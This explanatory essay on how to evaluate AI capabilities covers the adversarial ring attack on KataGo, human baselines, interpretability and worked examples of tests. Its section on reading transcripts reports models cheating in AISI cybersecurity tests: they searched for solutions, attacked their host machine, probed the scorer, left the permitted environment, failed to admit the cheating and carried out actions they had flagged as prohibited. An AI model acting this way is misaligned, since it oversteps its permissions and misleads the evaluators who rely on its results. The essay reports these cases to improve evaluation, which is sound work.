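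The second attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But amateurs could easily beat the attacker, so it was winning by exploiting a gap in KataGo's play rather than by being good at Go. Human experts could copy the method without a computer's help and consistently beat KataGo and other superhuman Go programs.

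KataGo's developer responded by having it practise from positions based on the attack, after which it never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The attacker won up to 92% of the time with a slight variation on the original attack, and its extra training took only 8% as much computing power as the defence.

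Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 90% of games against it, or 42% when the defender searched much further ahead. A separately trained attacker won 81%. The team then built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

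The new rings differed a little in size, position and what was inside them. People find them all about equally easy to handle, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular rings without learning the general idea.

KataGo remains superhuman against opponents who play normally. The attack refutes only the broader claim that KataGo can reliably judge when its stones are in danger. The attack doesn't show how often the problem would come up in ordinary games, since creating it took a lot of effort. An evaluator should report how much effort it took to find a failure. A search that finds no failures is good evidence of general ability only if it was thorough.

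### When people fail too

A defender of a model can reply that people also fail on variations and traps. They misread questions, fall for optical illusions and contradict themselves. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that when a personality questionnaire repeated a question, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time. In another test, people's answers to different wordings of a question agreed about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models were perfectly consistent.

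Those questions were about personality and opinions, so they don't measure ability. But they show that a person can understand a question and still answer it differently the next time. A model's failure on a variation therefore doesn't by itself prove that it lacks understanding, and the evaluator needs to know how people do under the same conditions.

Comparing models with people sometimes makes the models' failure look worse. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), both did the same visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Without the human results, a reader might have suspected that the pictures were unclear. Three people is a small sample, but even the lowest human score was 94.1%. Newer models may do better.

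In other cases, models score higher than people. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on single attempts at Humanity's First Exam, below the scores of the five best models. The models did better even though the selection of questions favoured people, since at least three of four raters had to answer an original question correctly and at least one earlier model had to get it wrong.

The raters' 90.8% isn't comparable with the models' 85.8%, because the models' score required 16 correct answers in a row. If the raters' mistakes were random, they would manage that only about 21% of the time (0.908^16), though people's mistakes, like the models', are probably concentrated in certain questions. A fair comparison would give people the same pictures, instructions, tools and number of attempts. On repeated attempts, a person remembers the first answer while a model starts afresh, so the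 evaluator might give each version to different people.

To test whether a model responds as people do, the evaluator also needs to know how closely people match one another. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated human studies matched the original results with an average R² of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62. A sensible target for the model is 0.84, since even a second group of people did not reach 1.

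The attack on KataGo was also unequal because nobody can freeze a Go master and practise against an unchanging copy, and people may have blind spots that such a search would find. An evaluator can make a fairer test by showing people and the system the same failure, explaining it, and then testing both on a new version. Novices can learn to defend against the ring this way. KataGo can't read an explanation, so it had to practise against the attack instead, and new versions still beat it. With a language model, the evaluator can put the explanation in the prompt and see whether the model applies it to new cases.

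### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators also need to check successes, because the system may have found a way around the task. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of letters and numbers. AISI counts it as cheating if the model takes a shortcut that breaks the rules or if it leaves the permitted part of the system.

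Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the machine they were running on, or probed the scoring software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

In METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If a model passed 50 such tasks and cheated at that rate, about eight of the passes would not show whether it had the ability under test, because it might have solved those tasks without cheating if it had needed to. To find out, the evaluator should remove the shortcut and run those tasks again.

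Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and when it did, the model sometimes went ahead anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

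METR was much more successful at detecting hidden clues, but in its mathematics problems a correct answer without adequate working was itself suspicious. In a cybersecurity test, a model can look up a solution with one command and no written reasoning, so the evaluator needs a record of every command and its result as well as the model's text.

AISI uses a language model to search these records, and people also review the transcripts behind its published capability results. It believes no successful cheating has affected those results, but says its automated monitor may miss attempts, so the true rate could be higher than the one it measured.

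### Looking inside

Even an honest transcript may not show whether a model worked out its answer or remembered it, but researchers can sometimes tell from the model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) of Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital.

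The researchers broke the model's activity down into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for Texas were active between the question and the answer. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, so its answer depended on an intermediate step about the state. They also found that the model used a more direct link from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

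The researchers found a similar mixture in arithmetic. When the model added 36 and 59, some features estimated the sum, others supplied the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5, and together they produced 95. This is closer to Levesque's pamphlet than to his impossible book of every sum. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the addition, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

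The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It also explains one answer at a time, so an evaluator would need to find the same mechanism behind a model's answers to many different questions before drawing a general conclusion. Outsiders rarely have access to the inside of a commercial model, but they can do a rougher version of the Dallas test by telling the model to suppose that Dallas is in California and checking whether its answer changes to Sacramento.

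### Testing a soldier from F.E.A.R.

Suppose a player has just been shot from the side and concludes that the soldiers in F.E.A.R. can work out how to surround an enemy. An evaluator could test this claim by predicting that the soldiers will move to the player's sides whenever that would help them, wherever the cover is. If they go to the nearest safe cover even when it takes them further from the player's side, the claim is wrong.

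Monolith's programmers and level designers gave the soldiers a lot of help. That is a good reason to test the soldiers in rooms Monolith did not design, though it doesn't refute the claim.

An evaluator can change the room to separate route planning from flanking, which are hard to tell apart in a fight. If the evaluator blocks a door and moves the window to another wall, a soldier will still find his way in, which shows that he can plan a route through a new arrangement. If the evaluator moves the free cover from beside the player to behind the soldiers, they will go there instead and will no longer appear to flank.

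To search for failures, the evaluator has to keep the soldiers alive for longer than usual. While playing as an invulnerable character, the evaluator could hold fire and keep moving to spots where a soldier's cover no longer protects him, to see whether the soldier ever does more than run from one hiding place to another.

An evaluator could also have people control the soldiers, with the same weapons and information about the player's location. If they couldn't get around the player either, the new room might just be a bad place for flanking. If they did it easily, the AI's failure would be stronger evidence that it lacks a general ability to flank.

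If the evidence is a transcript, the evaluator could compare the soldiers' dialogue with a log of their goals and plans. The log would show that the soldier who appeared at the player's side was only heading for cover, regardless of what he and the other soldiers were shouting.

Reading the code then settles the question, because it contains no flanking behaviour. The evaluator can also change part of the code, such as the penalty for attacking from the open, and see what changes in the game, much as the Anthropic researchers did with Texas. The player was wrong about the squad, but each soldier can navigate a building that the AI's programmers never saw.

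### Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on easy questions

According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on Humanity's First Exam, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on single attempts. Someone who saw that score might claim that Astra can answer any simple question about a text or picture. A testable version of that claim is that Astra answers questions most people find easy, and still does when the wording, objects or layout change. Repeated mistakes on one kind of easy question would count against it.

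Astra had no web search, programming tools or special instructions. Its developers probably did not train it on the questions, because Kelly and colleagues wrote new ones and have kept 432 of the 544 private. These conditions rule out several kinds of hidden help, but they may also make Astra look less able than it would be in normal use. With programming tools, for example, it could have enlarged part of a picture before counting the objects in it.

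On the strict measure, Astra solved 92.4% of the families, or about 126 of 136. If we treat these as a random sample of similar families, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so Astra's true rate is probably between 88% and 97%. The claim that it can answer *any* simple question is therefore false, but the evaluator should look at the ten or so families where it failed. If they all involve pictures, the claim might still be true of text. Most of the errors across all 18 models were visual, but some of those models are much weaker than Astra, so the same may not be true of its errors.

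Astra may have weak spots that the original questions miss, because those questions came from mistakes by five older models. Until 15 December, Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. An evaluator could also start with a picture that Astra gets right and gradually add objects, or make them overlap, until Astra begins to fail.

Human raters averaged 90.8%, so Astra appears to be more accurate than people on single attempts at these questions. To find out whether it is also more reliable, the evaluator would have to score people on whole families under the same rule.

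Checking the transcripts would show whether Astra's correct answers came from correct observations. The answer to the question about mugs without steam is 4, and a model could reach that number by missing one mug and counting another twice. The evaluator can ask Astra to list where each mug is, then compare the list with the picture. Asking the question without the picture would show how often Astra can guess the answer.

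Only OpenAI can inspect Astra's internal workings, but anyone can test it by editing a picture. Removing a mug with no steam should change the answer from 4 to 3, and removing a steaming mug should leave it at 4. Passing many checks like these, with different objects and scenes, would be good evidence that Astra was counting the right things. It would not show that Astra could do a long job without mistakes. If a model's mistakes are independent and it is 97% accurate on each step, it has less than an even chance of completing 23 steps without an error. A company that wanted Astra to check its stock from hundreds of photographs would have to test it on that job, including whether it notices and corrects its own mistakes.
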